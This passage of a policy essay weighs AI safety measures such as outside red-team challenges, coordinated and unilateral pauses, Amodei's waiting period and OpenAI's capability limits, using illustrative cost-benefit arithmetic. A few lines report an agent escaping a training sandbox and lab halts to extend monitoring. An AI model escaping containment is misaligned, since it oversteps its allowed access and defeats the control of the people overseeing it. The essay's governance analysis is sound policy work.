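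OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already contains a duty to pass, since the company promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI decides whether it has passed, and it can change the standard. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points to a clause that lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. One careless rival could therefore lower the standard for both companies, although OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

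A requirement that labs pass a safety test before release also needs a test that they could pass. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model's motives are safe, so a strict requirement could become an indefinite pause.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme that falls between external challenge and a general pause. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses related work, and then other labs do too. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place, and the labs resume work once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

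Under this scheme, the invented lab would have to stop some of its work because of the 25 points of uplift, and the two rival labs would have to stop related work. In Tang's version, the rivals would get access to the model so they could try to break it, and all three labs could keep training.

A lab that halts alone for two months after a bad test result falls two months behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to hide the result. That reason is weaker if the rivals halt too, because the lab then loses no ground to them. But the rivals lose two months because of a test they did not run on a model they have not seen, so they will want to check the result. A joint red-team exercise would let them do so. It could also help the labs decide when to resume, if they agreed to resume only after outsiders had tried and failed to break the new precautions.

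Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organize the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause under set conditions, hire one auditor to test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. They find the idea promising but regard competition law as a major obstacle, which a legal duty to pause would largely remove.

### When each is worth its cost

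A simple rule for choosing is to act when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, r is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and C is the cost of the measure, in the same units as L. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of danger at which the measure is worthwhile:

p > C / (r × L)

The table uses invented figures, with L set at 100.

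| Measure | r | C | Worthwhile if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge that prevents half the harm | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Challenge that prevents little | 0.05 | 1 | 20% |
| Challenge that prevents almost nothing | 0.01 | 1 | Never |
| Pause that all labs join | 0.9 | 20 | About 22% |
| Pause by one lab while others continue | 0.1 | 20 | Never |

If testing prevents half the harm, the net benefit is 50p − 1 for a challenge and 90p − 20 for a pause, where p is the chance of danger. A 5% chance therefore justifies a challenge but not a pause. Above about 22%, either is better than doing nothing, but the pause is better than the challenge only above 47.5%.

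Nobody knows whether testing prevents half the harm, and outside testers have yet to show publicly that they changed a release decision. If testers miss most flaws, or labs ignore what they find, r might be closer to 0.05. The challenge would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were at least 20%, and the pause would become the better option above about 22.4% instead of 47.5%. People who distrust testing therefore have good reason to favour a pause even if they agree with everyone else about how dangerous the model is.

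The size of the loss, L, matters as much. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, which implies a very large L. With L at 10,000 and the same costs, a pause is worthwhile above 0.22% and beats the more effective challenge above about 0.48%. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears expensive cyberattacks could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about a pause.

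But the cost of a pause may also be much higher than 20. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, for example if a less careful country had caught up. Grace addresses a different common fear, that people would stop AI and then not restart for an extremely long time, and thinks it is unlikely to come true.

The rule also leaves out a benefit of testing, which is that the result changes p. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones fail an outside test. A model that fails has about a 47% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 2.4% chance. A pause that was not worthwhile before the test becomes worthwhile if the model fails.

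Suppose the lab cannot repair anything, so the test is useful only for deciding whether to pause. Out of every 100 models, 17 fail, 8 of them dangerous. The average cost per model is 1 for the test and 3.4 for the pauses. The pauses prevent an average loss of 7.2 per model, so the net benefit is 2.8. Pausing for every model would have a net cost of 11 per model. A pause that depends on a good test can make sense when a general pause doesn't, and this is probably the strongest argument for Alaga and Schuett's approach.

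### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His view that careful choices can make the risks very small is consistent with a low p in the rule, and his concern about authoritarian states suggests a high C.

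Amodei does want a slowdown, and his most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. The rule is in effect a pause on one use of the model and, as he words it, would not prevent the lab from selling the model to customers in the meantime.

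The 60-day waiting period would fit well with external challenge, since a four-week exercise would leave 32 days for repairs and a retest. But the period would end whatever the testers found, unless the agency extended it. The law could make an unrepaired serious flaw a reason for an extension, which would turn the waiting period into a conditional pause.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

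| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has committed to try | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

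The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. The time gained from a halt depends heavily on which work stops. A six-week halt gains only three days because researchers who can't start a pretraining run can still improve their algorithms and their later training.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He disagrees with Amodei about the general pause. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible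 without losing to China.

The usual objection to a slowdown in America alone is that it lets China win. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Their argument is plausible while Chinese developers are behind and rely partly on American work, but it is much less reassuring if the pause lasts long enough for them to catch up.

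Amodei also hopes for some agreement with rival governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. His ranking gives a practical reason to try testing before a speed limit, although the measures that are easiest to negotiate may also protect people least.

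### OpenAI's limits and its own halts

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It still describes building smarter AI as imperative. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

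The proposal combines a movable cap with a requirement that labs show adequate safeguards at each threshold. The best argument for it is that shared limits would keep careful labs from falling behind careless ones. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they want every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

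The proposal leaves the first limit open, names nobody to check compliance, and sets no penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a proposal OpenAI presents as a starting point, but no lab could break the rule as it stands.

A limit relative to people also has to specify whether those people can use AI. Suppose a lab may build a model that scores up to twice as high as skilled people on some set of tasks. If those people score 50 without AI and 80 with it, the limit is either 100 or 160. Under the higher limit, better AI would raise the cap even if nobody had become better at monitoring it. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, doesn't help much here because it has no obvious human equivalent.

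OpenAI's halts are better evidence of what it is willing to do. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while it attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to look for evidence that its models behaved as intended.

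Constantin reports that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company said the halt came "at a real competitive cost".

These halts show that a leading lab can stop some of its most important work without a law or an agreement. The company also learned from them, because its staff kept testing while training was on hold. But they were responses to problems that had already occurred, and in August OpenAI itself chose what to stop and what evidence it needed to restart. An external challenge could have supplied independent evidence for that decision.

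OpenAI's leaders have also considered pausing together with rivals. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff about a possible voluntary pause with other labs, though getting them to agree might be difficult.

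### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employee letter that now has 1,386 signatures, asks only for the tools to slow down, though people sometimes take it for a call to pause. It says that society "may need the option to buy time". Signatories could disagree about whether to use that option.

According to the letter, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The case for the letter is that these tools take time to build and nobody can improvise them in an emergency. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that people must build the tools before they need them. If governments one day agreed to stop work on models above some level of danger, they would need a measurement they all trusted and inspectors with experience inside labs.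 Joint exercises could provide some of both, even if no lab ever had to stop because of one.

### Stopping alone

If the labs can't agree to stop together, a worried lab could stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against making this a moral duty. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the idea that safety-minded companies, employees and countries must all stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.

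Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows. A company with a six-month lead could spend those six months using very advanced AI for safety research, then release its next system just before a less careful competitor caught up. If it stopped today, it would give up its lead while the research models were still weaker, and leave the final steps to others. This is the pause with an r of 0.1 in the rule above.

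In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the affected staff to safety and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if others don't follow. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry, and can adapt it as other companies and countries join.

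A trial pause of this kind can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose the chance of danger is 40%. A pause that everyone joins then has a net benefit of 90 × 0.4 − 20, or 16. If nobody follows, assume that the lab resumes after a short time, having lost 2 and prevented nothing. If q is the chance that the others follow, the attempt pays off when

16q > 2(1 − q)

or when q is above about 11%. The result depends on the lab really being able to resume at low cost. If it lost its best researchers or its largest customers and the failed attempt cost 10, q would have to be above about 38%.

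Irving also disputes the assumption that companies would find it easier to promise "we will stop if you stop" than simply to stop. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies don't tend to do. Coordinated pausing has the same problem. A public result from a joint exercise would be clearer evidence of whether a model had failed, but it would still be just as hard to know whether a rival had secretly kept training.

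Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback plan is functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who think they are the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause including governments is still his first choice and a pause among safety-minded companies his second. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

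The two sides disagree less in practice than the argument suggests. Alexander supports mutual pauses, and Irving wants a lab that pauses alone to be ready to resume. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely but expects that reasonable forms of stopping alone would, on balance, help even the fallback plan. They mostly still disagree about the value of q, and nobody has much evidence about it. OpenAI's halts in August and September did not lead to a general pause, but OpenAI was repairing its own security and does not seem to have made restarting conditional on what its rivals did.

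### Does testing legitimise a race?

Critics of test-based rules worry that tests will make a dangerous race look respectable. Westover expects that letting companies proceed whenever auditors accept their safety cases will lead to "safetywashing" or regulatory capture, and that companies will continue as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices push others to adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in front, so other companies copy the racing along with the safety practices.

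A joint exercise is open to the same charge. A lab could advertise that three expert teams had examined its model without mentioning that they had found 18 flaws and probably missed another 12. Politicians might then conclude that the labs had the problem under control. The charge applies especially to Tang's version because the lab keeps training throughout, and rivals who take part would find it awkward to call for a halt afterwards.

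One reply is that the race is already happening without the tests. Refusing to test a model does not stop its developer, and it leaves everyone else with less evidence for demanding a stop. A pause also needs tests to determine which models it covers and when it can end, unless it covers all AI development or lasts for a fixed time. Lifland, for example, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible but also supports compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside labs. He thinks the government should be able to block releases and internal training, even though he expects its decisions to be contested.

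This reply works for testing that can lead to a stop, but it is much weaker when companies offer testing as a substitute for one. A voluntary exercise with no stated consequence for failure could easily become such a substitute. The organizers could reduce this danger by refusing to issue certificates and by publishing the number of unrepaired flaws. They should also decide before the exercise what happens if a serious flaw survives the retest, because a lab about to launch a product will have a strong incentive to argue that the flaw is minor.
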